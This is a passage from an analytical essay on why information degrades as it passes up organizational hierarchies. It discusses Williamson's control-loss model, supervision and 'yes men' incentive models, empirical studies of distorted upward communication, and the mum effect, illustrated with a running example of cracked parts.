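Here $x_k$ is the quality of the information the boss receives in round $k$, where 1 is perfect. The random term $g_k$ is the share that gets garbled. It is zero in about five rounds out of six and never more than 2 percent. The 0.003 stands for information that reaches her regardless of what she asks, such as routine accounts.

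In eight of ten simulation runs, control collapsed suddenly and permanently within 100 decision periods, at an unpredictable time. In the other two, it collapsed when the simulation ran longer.

Small errors can do this because the equation has a tipping point, at an information quality of about 0.985. If quality slips to 0.99 and no further garbling follows, it rises to 0.991 in the next round and the boss recovers. If it slips to 0.98, it drops to 0.979 in the next round and keeps falling. Below the tipping point, each round loses more than the routine accounts restore, until the boss knows almost nothing. A few unlucky rounds close together are enough to push quality that low.

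The collapse depends on the exponent of 1.2, which means that a poor question gets an even worse answer. In an earlier version, answer quality was proportional to question quality, and control varied but never collapsed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn thought this unrealistic and added the exponent, citing memory experiments in which people distorted material more when it made less sense to them. Those experiments give some support for an exponent above 1, but they don't establish its size or show that it applies to a boss and a worker who talk every week.

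The claim that collapse is inevitable also depends on the boss learning little from other sources. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn say that sources such as works councils can postpone the collapse but never prevent it. In their own program, enough additional information does prevent it. Garbling never removes more than 2 percent in a round, so if the 0.003 were 0.02, the boss would recover every loss at once and stay at 1 forever. They could reply that garbling in real organizations has no such ceiling, but that would be a further assumption. They concede that the model proves nothing and that nobody can directly falsify a claim about what happens eventually.

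They extend the argument to groups without bosses, such as a large partnership of lawyers. Members still need to know who has which expertise and who has time to spare. When the group grows too large for them to keep track, someone has to collect and pass on this information. Questions and answers then degrade in the same way, and members lose touch with one another without noticing.

Their real cases suggest that an organization can lose control in one respect and keep it in another. They argue that in the 2000s the oil company BP knew how much it was spending and earning, but its management didn't know how unsafe its operations were until the disasters at its Texas refinery and on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. In the 1980s one of them came across a United Nations soil survey in Sierra Leone that had stopped after a few months because the local government hadn't provided transport.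 The foreign experts were still there two or three years later, and the project's budget was probably in order. He never learned how far up the news had traveled, but he supposed that someone had decided not to tell his superior. If so, the information was lost through a deliberate choice, which the model rules out by assuming that the worker is honest.

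## The view that layers can filter reports without losing control

Some organization theorists and economists think Williamson's picture is too gloomy because layers can leave out most of what they receive without harm. In the firm with 100 technicians, for example, most of the pages they write each week would not change any of the director's decisions. People can also correct errors they inherit, so losses need not multiply from link to link.

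### Conclusions without the evidence

In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing a conclusion from evidence and passing on only the conclusion. If a technician reports that a delivery is unsafe, nobody above her has to think about crack lengths or sample sizes. One person, usually someone close to the evidence, interprets it, and everyone else can act on the result.

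This saving carries a risk, because a receiver who has only the conclusion can't easily check it and must judge it by how much she trusts the sender. The message also omits the sender's doubts. The technician found three cracked parts in ten, but the report "unsafe" leaves out that a sample of ten from a delivery with a true fault rate of only 10 percent would contain three or more cracked parts about 7 percent of the time.

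Small doubts left out of reports can add up, even when each report is reasonable. Suppose three team leads are each 90 percent sure that their part of a project is ready, and each reports "ready". Their manager then tells the director that everything is ready. If the three judgments are independent, the chance that the manager is right is 73 percent, but nobody has reported that figure. Each team lead could have conveyed the doubt by adding a few words, such as "90 percent sure".

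### Passing up only the hard problems

The economist Luis Garicano gave filtering a more positive role in a model he published in 2000. Workers meet problems as they produce, some common and some rare. Learning to solve each kind of problem is costly, so a firm does best to teach its workers the common ones and leave the rare ones to a few specialists. A worker who can't solve a problem asks someone in the layer above, who either solves it or passes it on. Each question takes up that person's time, even if they don't know the answer.

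Suppose each worker meets one problem a day. Let $F_k$ be the share of problems that somebody in layer $k$ or below can solve, counting the workers as layer 0, and let $h$ be the fraction of a day that one question takes. For each worker, the next layer up then needs $h(1-F_k)$ people. With $h = 0.5$, the firm with 100 technicians could look like this:

| Layer | Problems arriving per day | Solved | Passed up | People needed |
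|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians | 100 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Team leads | 40 | 32 | 8 | 20 |
| Managers | 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Director | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The director never hears of 98 of the day's 100 problems. She has lost no control over them, because somebody has solved each one.

Garicano assumes that people recognize the problems they can't solve and describe them correctly to the next person. The team lead in the story of the cracked parts did neither. Suppose that at every link, one in ten of the problems that should go up doesn't, because somebody wrongly believes he has dealt with it. The firm still solves about 95 of its 100 daily problems. But 27 percent of the problems that only the director can solve never reach her, since $0.9^3$ is about 0.73. Williamson's multiplication therefore still applies, but only to the problems that have to cross every link. Such a hierarchy would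 look well run on almost any average and still fail on the rare cases that most need the director's attention.

### Supervision that doesn't compound

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, directly challenged the idea that control loss multiplies across layers. They found that shirking, one possible source of control loss, need not limit the size of a firm if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them.

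In *Incentives in Hierarchies*, Mookherjee (2009) reviews an argument that assumes each supervisor divides his time equally among his subordinates. The more time he spends on a subordinate, the more likely he is to learn how much that subordinate worked. The owner pays anyone seen shirking only for the time he worked, and pays everyone else the full wage. An owner who supervises all the workers herself can't expand for long, because each new worker reduces the chance that she catches any given worker shirking.

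A made-up example shows how hiring supervisors changes this. Suppose the owner, without supervisors, makes the most profit with ten workers. Each works 80 percent of the week, brings in $80 and costs $60 on average, so her profit is $200. She would earn $100 by doing the production work herself. Now she hires ten supervisors and watches them exactly as she watched the workers, for the same pay, so they also work 80 percent of the week. That gives each supervisor enough time to watch eight workers as closely as she watched ten. The firm has 80 workers who bring in $6,400 and 90 employees who cost $5,400, so profit rises to $1,000. Another layer on the same pattern gives 640 workers and a profit of $7,400.

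In general, a new layer raises profit by

$$\Delta\pi = \frac{M}{m}\,(\pi_1 - v)$$

where $M$ is the number of production workers after the expansion, $m$ the number the owner can best supervise herself, $\pi_1$ her profit in that case and $v$ what she would earn by doing the production work herself. If supervising pays better than working alone, the increase is positive for every layer and grows with the firm.

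Supervisors in the example waste a fifth of the week, just as workers do. But this only means that each supervisor watches fewer people, so the owner hires more supervisors. Production workers still work 80 percent of the week, however many layers are above them. Control loss therefore becomes a wage cost that grows roughly in proportion to the firm, and Beckmann had already shown that such a cost can't limit the firm's size.

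The result in Calvo and Wellisz's model depends on surprise inspections. If people know when someone is watching, they work only at those times, so each hour of work requires an hour of supervision. Supervisors must be watched in the same way, so the owner would have to spend as many hours watching as all her production workers spend working.

Camacho and White (1981) answered them in the same journal with *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm*. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call this reply a mathematical refutation and say that only "brave additional assumptions" could rescue the no-limit result. That verdict seems too strong. Mookherjee derived the no-limit result again 28 years after the reply, and his derivation works on its stated assumptions, though the assumptions themselves are easier to attack. He also reports that the result holds in some more realistic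 versions, for instance when owners judge supervisors by what their workers produce.

One assumption is that a manager's only job is to supervise. Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, instead made each worker's revenue depend on his own effort and that of every manager above him. In the example, a worker under one layer of supervisors would then bring in $64 instead of $80. The firm with 80 workers would take in $5,120, pay $5,400 in wages and lose $280 instead of earning $1,000. Qian found that firm size is again limited if nobody can be induced to work the full week.

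Mookherjee objects that Qian never explains why a manager's effort should matter apart from its effect on the people he supervises. Williamson's account suggests that it matters because managers also pass on information and instructions, and a manager who does this badly makes good workers less useful. Managers have no such role in Calvo and Wellisz's model, where workers already know what to do and supervisors see effort correctly. The model shows that laziness need not compound across layers, but it does not show the same for garbled reports.

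Supervisors in the model also report honestly. Jean Tirole dropped this assumption in 1986 and let the supervisor hide evidence, but not invent it. When conditions are good, a worker can reach a modest target with little effort. He therefore wants the owner to believe that conditions are bad, and he may bribe the supervisor to report finding nothing. The owner can prevent this by rewarding the supervisor for disclosing evidence and by weakening the worker's incentives, so that the worker has less to gain from a bribe. Both measures tend to reduce her profit. According to Mookherjee, such collusion limits firm size in one later model but not in another, where supervisors with overlapping areas can check each other's reports. He concluded in 2009 that economists still had no workable theory of firm size based on supervision and collusion.

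### Correcting an inherited error

Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller (1980) dealt with messages. They wrote $X_L$ for the message that arrives at level $L$ from level $L+1$ and described the error made on the way as

$$X_L - X_{L+1} = (\rho - 1)X_{L+1} + \mu_L$$

where $\mu_L$ is a random slip. They argued that effective monitoring could bring $\rho$ below 1, and concluded that organizations can grow without limit and without losing efficiency.

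Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this view as a misconception. They say a value below 1 would mean that a copy can reflect the original more faithfully than the original itself, which no amount of monitoring can achieve.

They are right that the equation proves little if $X$ is the message itself, because $\rho$ below 1 then only means that each receiver scales the message down until, after enough levels, nothing is left. The argument works better if $X$ is the error in the message, the gap between what a level hears and the truth. Then $\rho = 0.5$ means that each level removes half of the error it inherits before adding a new error of its own. If the new errors have a standard deviation of four points, the standard deviation of the total error is about 4.6 points after three links and stays there however long the chain is. With no correction, it is about 7 points after three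 links and 13 after ten.

No copy can be more accurate than the original, but a manager works from a team lead's copy, which she can improve if she has another source, such as the technician, the test record or the finished product. The objection therefore holds when each person has only the previous message, as in Bartlett's experiments, but not in an organization where people can look facts up. Looking them up may not undo a slant, though. When Jagiello and Hills gave people late in a chain the original articles, the bias that had built up along the chain persisted.

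General knowledge can also reduce the average error in reports, though it can make unusual reports less accurate. Suppose a supplier's deliveries usually have a fault rate of 10 percent, and a manager hears "30 percent" on the strength of ten parts. Over many deliveries, she will be closer to the truth on average if she assumes a somewhat lower figure, but she will be wrong about the one delivery for which the supplier changed its material. Retelling experiments have found the same drift toward expectations.

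Marris and Mueller also said that errors grow linearly with the length of the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn call this illogical because a link can garble only what is still correct. The two sides may be measuring different things. If a message is either intact or garbled, the intact share shrinks according to Williamson's formula, but if the message is a number that gains an independent error at every link, the variance of its total error grows linearly.

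### Departments and manufacturers

In 1978, the management scholar William Ouchi reported on control loss in 215 departments, using averages from 2,363 questionnaires. He distinguished behavior control, in which a manager watches how people work, from output control, in which she measures what they produce. Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but behavior control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next.

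This fits the idea that a count on a form is distorted less in passing between levels than an impression of somebody's work. It is weak evidence against Williamson, though, because three levels have only two links between them, and even at 90 percent control per link, 81 percent would remain. Levels can also be consistent without being accurate, since they can all rely on the same misleading figure. The result for behavior control does not prove a loss either. Ouchi concluded that local conditions determine how closely a manager needs to watch people, and if so, a sensible superior would not want managers at every level to watch equally closely.

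In his doctoral thesis, *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck (2004) examined 784 publicly traded US manufacturers with annual sales above $500 million, mostly using data for 1998. He tested four disadvantages of size that Williamson had listed in 1975: alienated employees, senior managers who have lost touch and serve themselves, weak incentives, and distorted communication. He estimated how each was related to growth and profitability, allowing for the advantages of size.

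Three of the four factors were associated with worse performance. Out-of-touch management had the strongest result, with a standardized coefficient of −0.61 for growth (0 means no relation). The coefficients for communication distortion were −0.16 for profitability and +0.09 for growth, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Canbäck rated the communication distortion hypothesis inconclusive, with a p-value of 21 percent.

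This is not evidence that communication in large firms is fine. Canbäck had no measure of distortion, so he used the number of hierarchical levels, which he could find for 386 of the firms. A firm whose managers communicate well can function with more levels, and in Williamson's own model it should have them. If most firms have roughly the number of levels that suits them, tall firms needn't be less profitable than flat ones, even if each added level garbles information. The test can't show whether cumulative loss is absent or firms have adjusted to it.

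### Independent errors or checked ones

Williamson's formula for cumulative control, $a^{n-1}$, holds only if every link in the hierarchy distorts the same share of the information it receives and nobody further along corrects the distortion.

The errors may not be independent. Suppose one finding in ten doesn't fit the firm's forms, and every link drops those findings and no others. The first link removes them all, so the later links lose nothing more. After three links the director has 90 percent of the findings, rather than the 73 percent the formula predicts. But she has none of the ones that don't fit the forms, and adding or removing a layer won't change that.

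Repair changes the result more. Let $A_k$ be the share of information that is correct after $k$ links, and suppose that each link also restores a fraction $q$ of what has gone wrong earlier:

$$A_{k+1} = aA_k + q(1 - A_k)$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$, the share levels off at two thirds. The difference from Williamson's formula is small in a short chain, with 78 percent correct after three links compared with 73 percent under his formula. After nine links, the figures are 68 percent and 39 percent. Canbäck noted that no American business had more than ten levels when he did his research, so nine links is about the longest chain anyone could study there.

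The size of $q$ probably depends on how soon results come in. A manager who hears that sales are excellent can check this against the week's takings. The director who hears that testing is on track will also learn about the cracks from results, but only after assembly, which is too late for her decision.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to follow particular facts through real hierarchies with different numbers of layers. They would need to know the truth at the bottom, perhaps by planting faulty parts among those that technicians test, and to record what each person above believed and passed on. They could then count how often a fact that was wrong at one layer was right at the next, and find out what the person who corrected it had consulted. If such corrections almost never happen, and each layer distorts about the same share of what reaches it, Williamson's formula is a fair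 description. If they happen often enough, and before the decision is made, extra layers reduce accuracy only slightly. Researchers would have to count rare and routine findings separately, because a hierarchy could correct nearly all the errors in its sales figures but hardly any in its reports of cracks.

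## The view that subordinates shade reports to protect their careers

A manager can correct an error in a report only if she has the facts, and the people who know them may prefer that she doesn't. In the firm with the cracked parts, the director decides which team leads become managers. A team lead who reports cracks may look unable to handle his suppliers, while one who reports "minor defects" looks competent until the parts fail. Many economists and organization theorists see his choice of words as a reasonable response to this incentive. On their view, he fully understood the technician's finding and softened it because reporting it plainly would have hurt his chances of promotion.

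### What the truth costs

Barndt summarizes Herbert Simon's account in *Administrative Behavior* of when a subordinate reports information to his superior. He will report it if it has no unpleasant consequences for him. He will also report it if she would hear of it anyway, since it is better to tell her first, or if she needs it to deal with her own superiors and would be embarrassed without it.

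A constructed model puts these considerations together. Let $c$ be the damage to the team lead's prospects if he reports the cracks, and $L$ the damage if he hides them and the director finds out. Let $q$ be the chance that she finds out while she can still hold it against him. Finally, let $A$ stand for how much he cares about his prospects and $g$ for how much he dislikes misleading her, whatever the consequences. He hides the cracks if

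$$A(c - qL) > g$$

Suppose $c = 4$, $L = 10$, $q = 0.2$ and $g = 3$. Hiding the cracks then improves the team lead's prospects by two points. If $A = 1$, he reports them, because two is less than three, but if he cares twice as much about his prospects, the gain counts as four and he hides them. If he trusts the director not to blame him for bad news, so that $c$ is only 1, hiding the cracks worsens his prospects by one point, and greater ambition gives him more reason to report them.

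If people reason like this, ambition alone should predict distortion poorly, because an ambitious person also has more to lose from being caught. Trust should predict it better, and ambition should distort reports most where trust is low. How long people stay in a job should matter too. If the cracks take two years to cause trouble and the team lead expects to move on in one, $q$ is close to zero.

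### Comparing two lists of problems

In the best-known early test, *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies* (1962), William Read studied pairs of managers, each consisting of a superior and one of his subordinates. He asked both to rank the subordinate's problems at work and treated close agreement as a sign of accurate upward communication. He also measured how much the subordinate wanted to advance, how much he trusted his superior, and how much influence he thought the superior had.

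A hypothetical case shows how sensitive such a measure can be. A team lead ranks his five biggest problems as faulty parts, staffing, schedule, tools and training. He tells his manager about all of them except the faulty parts, so she ranks faulty parts last and the other four in the same order as he does. A standard rank correlation, which is 1 for identical lists, is 0 for these two, even though they differ only in where they place the faulty parts.

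Read found that the more strongly subordinates wanted to advance, the less accurately their superiors understood their problems. This relationship was stronger among subordinates who distrusted their superiors. The superior's perceived influence also mattered, but less.

Comparing the superior's list with the subordinate's was better evidence than a confession would have been, because the subordinate didn't have to admit to hiding anything, or even notice that he had. But the lists could also differ because the superior was told about a problem and forgot it. Or an ambitious subordinate might spend his time impressing people elsewhere in the firm, so that his superior saw less of him and their lists differed even though he hid nothing from her.

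In *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Hierarchical Organizations* (1973), Athanassiades treated distortion as a way for subordinates to get what they need. Barndt reports that Athanassiades studied two occupational groups and found more distortion among people who had a stronger drive to rise or felt insecure, and less among people who had more autonomy in their work. The finding on insecurity extends the career explanation to people with no hope of promotion, who may still fear losing their jobs. A firm therefore can't expect honest reports merely because it has few promotions to offer.

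### Trust holds up better than ambition

Karlene Roberts and Charles O'Reilly tested the same three factors in *Failures in Upward Communication in Organizations* (1974). They found support for the role of trust but much less for ambition or the superior's influence. Burchette and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1977 study of four organizations, as did O'Reilly in 1978 using laboratory and field evidence. O'Reilly found slightly less intentional distortion among people with little ambition, but the statistical support was so weak that he considered ambition of little importance. According to Barndt, trust was strongly related to open and accurate communication in every study he reviewed on the question.

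The results for influence do not fit the career view well. An influential superior can do more to help or harm a subordinate's career, so subordinates should be more careful around her. Barndt reports the reverse, a modest tendency for people to communicate more openly with influential superiors. One likely reason is that an influential superior can fix problems, whereas telling a powerless manager about cracked parts carries the same risk and achieves nothing.

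O'Reilly and Roberts also ran three experiments, reported in *Information Filtration in Organizations* (1974), in which they varied whether information had to go up, down or sideways. People sending information upward favored items that would please the receiver, but they sent about the same share of important items as of all items. In Boyles and Wicker's role-playing study of research projects, participants sent upward a larger share of important items than of all items, by 9 percentage points in one experiment and 12 in the other.

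An employee may hold back important information because he doesn't realize its importance. But Tourish and Robson's *Critical upward feedback in organisations* quotes a later review by O'Reilly and others, which says that subordinates who distrust a superior will suppress unfavorable information "even if they know that such information is useful for decision making".

However, O'Reilly found in 1978 that trust does not remove the bias, as subordinates were reluctant to pass on important but unfavorable information even to superiors they trusted. Defenders of the career view could reply that nobody trusts a superior completely. But people may also dislike giving bad news, in which case some distortion would remain even if their careers were safe.

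Some studies have found that ambition is associated with honesty. In *Why Do Subordinates Lie To Their Superiors?*, Hubbell (2000) contrasts Read and Athanassiades with an experiment by Jeannie Gaines (1980) that suggested the opposite. Hubbell's earlier test partly agreed with Gaines, since participants in the high-ambition condition tended to choose more truthful messages than those in the low-ambition condition. In two experiments from the 1950s, by Harold Kelley and Arthur Cohen, people in low positions with no prospect of moving up sent more irrelevant material to those above them. A chance of promotion may therefore lead people both to shade their reports and to keep them relevant.

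Not every study links distortion to trust, either. The doctoral dissertation *The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations* looked for links between people's inclination to distort bad news and four characteristics, including the quality of their relationship with their superior. It found some weak correlations but no conclusive evidence for any of the four.

### Why the studies disagree

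Researchers disagree partly because they defined ambition differently. Gaines combined the desire for a higher position with the desire to achieve something. The desire to achieve gives people a reason to report problems, such as cracked parts, that get in the way of good work. A study that measures only the desire for promotion would miss this effect. A study that combines the two could find that ambitious people report more problems, fewer, or about the same number, depending on which desire was stronger in its sample.

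Researchers also counted different things as distortion. Hubbell distinguishes leaving out relevant facts, stating falsehoods, being vague and changing the subject. The team lead's "minor defects under review" is mostly vague. He would count as honest in a study that asked only about false statements, but probably as inaccurate under Read's comparison of rankings. Hubbell suggests that Gaines reached a different result because she separated types of message, whereas Read and Athanassiades asked subordinates whether they distorted information. However, Read's measure did not require subordinates to admit distortion.

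Questionnaires raise a further problem when the same person answers every question. Paul Muchinsky's survey of 695 employees at a public utility, summarized in the Institute for PR's *Organizational Communication*, measured trust, accuracy and mobility all as perceptions. An employee who is fed up with his boss may rate her as untrustworthy and their communication as poor without having hidden anything from her. Answers like his would produce a correlation between trust and accuracy. Being fed up has no obvious effect on how ambitious people say they are, so it wouldn't strengthen the correlation between ambition and accuracy in the same way. The stronger correlation for trust in surveys may therefore come partly from the method.

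Managers and subordinates also describe the same exchanges differently. In a 1996 study that Tourish and Robson cite, managers reported receiving far more criticism from subordinates than subordinates reported giving, although both reported the same amount of praise. A researcher who asked only the managers would conclude that bad news was reaching them quite well.

Laboratory experiments avoid these problems, but the participants' careers aren't at stake. A student who plays an ambitious manager for an hour can't lose a promotion, so a weak effect of ambition in the laboratory is poor evidence of its effect in a firm.

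*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* describes the evidence as inconsistent, citing Glauser's 1984 review of upward communication. It says filtering is most likely when a subordinate is ambitious and has little trust in the superior. This combination was also the most harmful to upward communication in Read's study, as the model above predicts. If this is right, averaging over trusting and distrustful subordinates would understate the effect of ambition among those who distrust their superiors.

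It is also unclear whether trust produces honesty or the other way around. Hubbell reports that Fulk and Mani (1986) found that subordinates communicated more when their superiors communicated often with them, and distorted and withheld more when their superiors withheld information. A superior who hears only good news until something breaks may start keeping things to herself, and her subordinates may then trust her less. A firm that wanted to use the link between trust and honesty could start with what its managers tell their staff, which is easier to change than the staff's ambition.

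### Superiors who hear agreement

Subordinates can also protect their careers by agreeing with the boss. Tourish and Robson draw on ingratiation theory, which holds that people of lower status exaggerate their agreement with people of higher status to gain influence with them. Their example is the British retailer Marks & Spencer, whose profits collapsed in the late 1990s. People who reported directly to the chairman later admitted that they had avoided bringing him bad news because they feared his anger.

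Tourish and Robson surveyed 146 of the 3,500 employees at a European health-care organization and also conducted interviews and focus groups. Senior managers received little informal feedback, and what they did receive tended to be too positive. They overestimated how much feedback they received, were unwilling to consider that it might be distorted, and discouraged criticism. The study covers one organization, so it can't establish how common this is, but it suggests why a superior may fail to correct for flattery. People tend to overrate their own abilities, so praise sounds accurate to them, and the few employees who disagree seem to have poor judgment.

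### Yes men

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers may tell a supervisor what he already believes even if he is not vain and doesn't mind bad news. They do this because of how firms reward effort when they can't measure results directly.

Suppose the firm wants the technician to test parts carefully, but nobody will know the true fault rate until much later. The firm can only compare her report with the opinion of her team lead, who has seen a few parts himself. It therefore pays her more, or promotes her sooner, the closer her report is to his opinion. This seems sensible at first. Careful testing brings her report closer to the truth, and because his opinion is also related to the truth, it brings her report closer to his opinion on average.

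But the technician usually has some idea of what the team lead thinks, perhaps because he praised the supplier at lunch. The report that serves her best is then her guess at his opinion, based on both her test result and this hint.

Here is a constructed example with numbers. The technician's test indicates a fault rate of 30 percent, with a standard error of 6 points. The team lead's opinion has a standard error of 8 points. The hint suggests that he believes 10 percent, with a standard error of 5. Her test result is a rather poor guide to his opinion, because both the test and the opinion may be wrong, which gives a variance of $6^2 + 8^2 = 100$. The hint has a variance of only 25. Weighting each clue by the inverse of its variance gives her best report:

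$$r = \frac{30/100 + 10/25}{1/100 + 1/25} = 14$$

She found a fault rate of 30 percent and reports 14 percent. A small part of this reduction is reasonable, since the team lead's opinion is also evidence about the parts. But if she only wanted to give her best estimate, she would report about 24 percent.

Her report is now of little use to the team lead. His opinion alone has a standard error of 8 points. An honest report of the test result would reduce it to 4.8. Her shaded report reduces it only to about 7.5, even if he knows that she shades and by what rule, because the report largely reflects her impression of his opinion, and he doesn't know exactly what that impression was.

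The hint also weakens her incentive to test carefully. Suppose a careful test has a standard error of 6 points and a quick one has a standard error of 12. Without a hint, careful testing reduces the expected squared gap between her report and his opinion from 208 to 100. With the hint, it reduces the figure only from 22.3 to 20, because she can already guess his opinion fairly closely. The firm would have to make her bonus about 47 times as sensitive to the gap to give her the same incentive as before.

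In this example she reports 14 however small the bonus is, because nothing pulls her toward honesty. If she also dislikes departing from what she found, the size of the bonus matters. Let $b$ be the weight she gives to the bonus relative to that dislike. Her best report is then $(14b + 30)/(b + 1)$:

| Weight of the bonus, $b$ | Fault rate she reports |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 3 | 18% |
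| 7 | 16% |

A firm that raises the bonus to get more careful testing therefore gets less honest reports. Prendergast concluded that firms may do best to give up incentive pay altogether and accept less effort in exchange for honesty. He also expected firms with this problem to centralize decisions more, because there is less to gain from letting subordinates decide when their reports mostly repeat the superior's opinion.

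Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that the trade-off comes from using the wrong contract. Under what they call integrity contracts, a worker makes the effort and reports truthfully. A variation on the example shows how this might be possible. The firm could ask the technician for her test result and, separately, for what she thinks the team lead believes. She answers 30 and 10. The firm calculates 14 for her and pays her according to how close that is to the team lead's opinion. She can't improve on 14 by lying about either number, and the team lead sees the 30.

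The arithmetic works, but the firm has to know how reliable the test, the opinion and the hint are. The technician also has to tell the team lead, in effect, that she thinks he is wrong by 20 points. If he resents this and has other ways to hold back her career, the contract doesn't protect her. It would be simpler for him to keep his opinion to himself until she has reported, because without a hint her best report is the 30 percent she found.

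The model predicts that subordinates will slant reports toward what their manager already believes. A technician who thinks the team lead is pessimistic about the supplier would exaggerate the faults. As with retelling, this conformity makes reports too positive only if managers are optimistic to begin with. If reports are too positive even when managers are not optimistic, the managers must be rewarding good news itself. Conforming to the boss's view and seeking a reward for good news would produce the same report for an optimistic boss, so a researcher would need to study bosses who expect the worst to separate the two motives.

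### Careers and grain

There has been little evidence from real careers. In his 1999 survey, *The Provision of Incentives in Firms*, Prendergast observed that economists made large claims about the importance of incentives but had done little to test those claims on workers. One test comes from government.

During the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese campaign of rapid collectivization and industrialization that began in 1958, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests. The government first announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tons and later revised it to 200 million. The exaggeration was dangerous because the state based the amount of grain it took partly on reported harvests. If a village grew 100 tons and the state took a quarter of the reported harvest, an accurate report would leave the village 75 tons, while a report of 150 tons would leave it only 62.5. Tens of millions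 of people died in the famine that followed.

James Kung and Shuo Chen asked in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011) why the state took so much more grain from some provinces than others. They compared provinces under full members of the Communist Party's Central Committee with provinces under alternate members, who ranked just below. Alternates had a strong reason to seek promotion, because full membership brought much greater power, status and privileges. Full members had less reason to, since the next step was the Politburo, which few could enter. Excess grain procurement was about 3 percent higher in provinces under alternate members, which Kung and Chen associated with roughly 1.1 additional deaths per thousand people.

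This test avoids the main weaknesses of the questionnaires because Kung and Chen did not have to ask officials how ambitious they were or whether they lied, and the officials had real careers at stake. However, they measured how much grain provincial leaders took, not what the leaders reported. A leader might have taken too much because he passed on inflated harvest figures, which would be upward distortion. He might also have known the true figures and taken too much to prove his zeal. The party also did not assign ranks at random, so alternates and full members may have differed in other ways that affected procurement, such as age or the kind of province they governed.

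Even if false reports explain the whole difference, that doesn't show that alternates had more to fear from reporting the truth. Beijing had made its harvest expectations very clear. In Prendergast's terms, this was an almost perfect hint, and an official who wanted promotion only had to repeat it.

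## The view that people withhold bad news without weighing their careers

Suppose the team lead in the story of the cracked parts is a month from retirement and his pension is safe. He has no promotion to lose, so concern for his career gives him little reason to write "minor defects" instead of "cracked". He might still write "minor defects". Telling the director that her product is in trouble is unpleasant and may seem rude, and he may have learned over decades of working for other people never to bring a boss a problem without a solution. On this view, discomfort, politeness and learned caution are enough to stop people from reporting bad news to their superiors, even if nobody calculates how honesty would affect their career.

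### Bad news for strangers

The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the mum effect in 1970, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they wanted to show that people avoid passing on news simply because it is bad, so they designed an experiment that removed other common reasons for silence, such as a working relationship between messenger and recipient or an obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. Participants learned that a stranger should phone home because good or bad news was waiting for him. They were more willing to tell him which kind of news it was when it was good.

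These participants still had to face the stranger, so they may have worried that he would dislike them for bringing bad news. O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, tested people who would not meet the recipient. They "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Some cards carried important messages and others trivial ones, and the news was either good or bad for the recipient. People returned more of the cards with good news when the message was important, but the kind of news made no difference when it was trivial. The pattern held in every city except Madrid.

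Someone who finds a postcard on a bus has no career at stake and can keep the card without the recipient ever learning who kept it. The result could come from sympathy for the recipient or from a vague guilt about having a part in the bad news. It could also come from eagerness to pass on good news, without any reluctance to pass on bad news. Either reluctance or eagerness would give recipients too rosy a picture.

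Tesser and Rosen also reported, in 1975, that people tell bad news more readily to uninvolved third parties than to the person it concerns. If the same is true in firms, uninvolved colleagues could hear about the cracks well before the director does.

### Sparing oneself or the hearer

A messenger may be protecting himself or the person who gets the news. He may also care mainly about how he looks to others, or he may feel uncomfortable even when no one is watching. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, points out that researchers have often confused these two distinctions. In several earlier experiments, including one by Bond and Anderson in 1987, researchers recorded what messengers did and concluded that the messengers were mostly protecting their own image.

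Dibble asked students to imagine accidentally seeing a close friend's exam score. The friend, who needed a certain score to graduate on time, asked about it in person, by text message or by e-mail. After excluding people who misremembered how the friend had made contact, Dibble had 309 responses. On a scale from 1 to 7, reluctance to share the score averaged 5.4 if the friend had failed and 2.3 if the friend had passed. Since 5.4 is well above the midpoint, the students seem to have been reluctant to give bad news and not merely eager to give good news.

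Participants were as reluctant to give the friend bad news by e-mail as face to face, whereas worry about how they looked should have made them more reluctant face to face. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of being blamed, with standardized coefficients of 0.79 and 0.12. Fear of making a bad impression did not significantly predict it.

Self-protection probably matters more at work than it did in Dibble's scenario, because a director might well blame a team lead for cracked parts, while a friend who has failed an exam can hardly blame the person who happened to see the score. Many of the students who would hate to tell a friend about a failed exam would also apparently do it anyway. Whether the news was good or bad accounted for about 53 percent of the variation in reluctance but only 11 percent of the variation in how likely they said they were to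 share it.

Some hesitation comes from the time it takes to put bad news into words, rather than from reluctance. In two experiments with 135 and 138 participants, people gave a stranger good, neutral or bad news, either from a script or in their own words. Both experiments provided evidence that people delay bad news out of politeness, and the second also provided evidence that they need extra time to plan what to say.

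### Bad news for a boss

Bisel, Messersmith and Kelley (2012), in *Supervisor-Subordinate Communication*, argue that a hierarchy changes the mum effect. They start from the sociological idea of "face", the public image that people claim for themselves and normally help others to keep. Two strangers who nearly collide in a doorway both apologize, because each has got in the other's way. An order would usually be a much greater imposition, but employees have agreed to take orders in return for pay, and they expect criticism from a boss. Because the boss doesn't expect criticism from them, their criticism threatens her image more than hers threatens theirs, so they keep quiet or speak vaguely. Bisel and colleagues call this the hierarchical mum effect.

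They present it as a set of propositions, without new data, and careers are part of it. They write that looking foolish in front of a boss can harm a subordinate's job security and advancement, and that people who agree with their superiors tend to get better ratings, which lead to more pay and promotion.

They also propose that the hierarchy gives bosses no reason to protect their subordinates' image. Yet Larson reported in 1989 that supervisors, too, are reluctant to give feedback to struggling employees and often put it off. A supervisor risks little by telling a subordinate that his work is poor, so discomfort is a more likely explanation for the delay than ambition.

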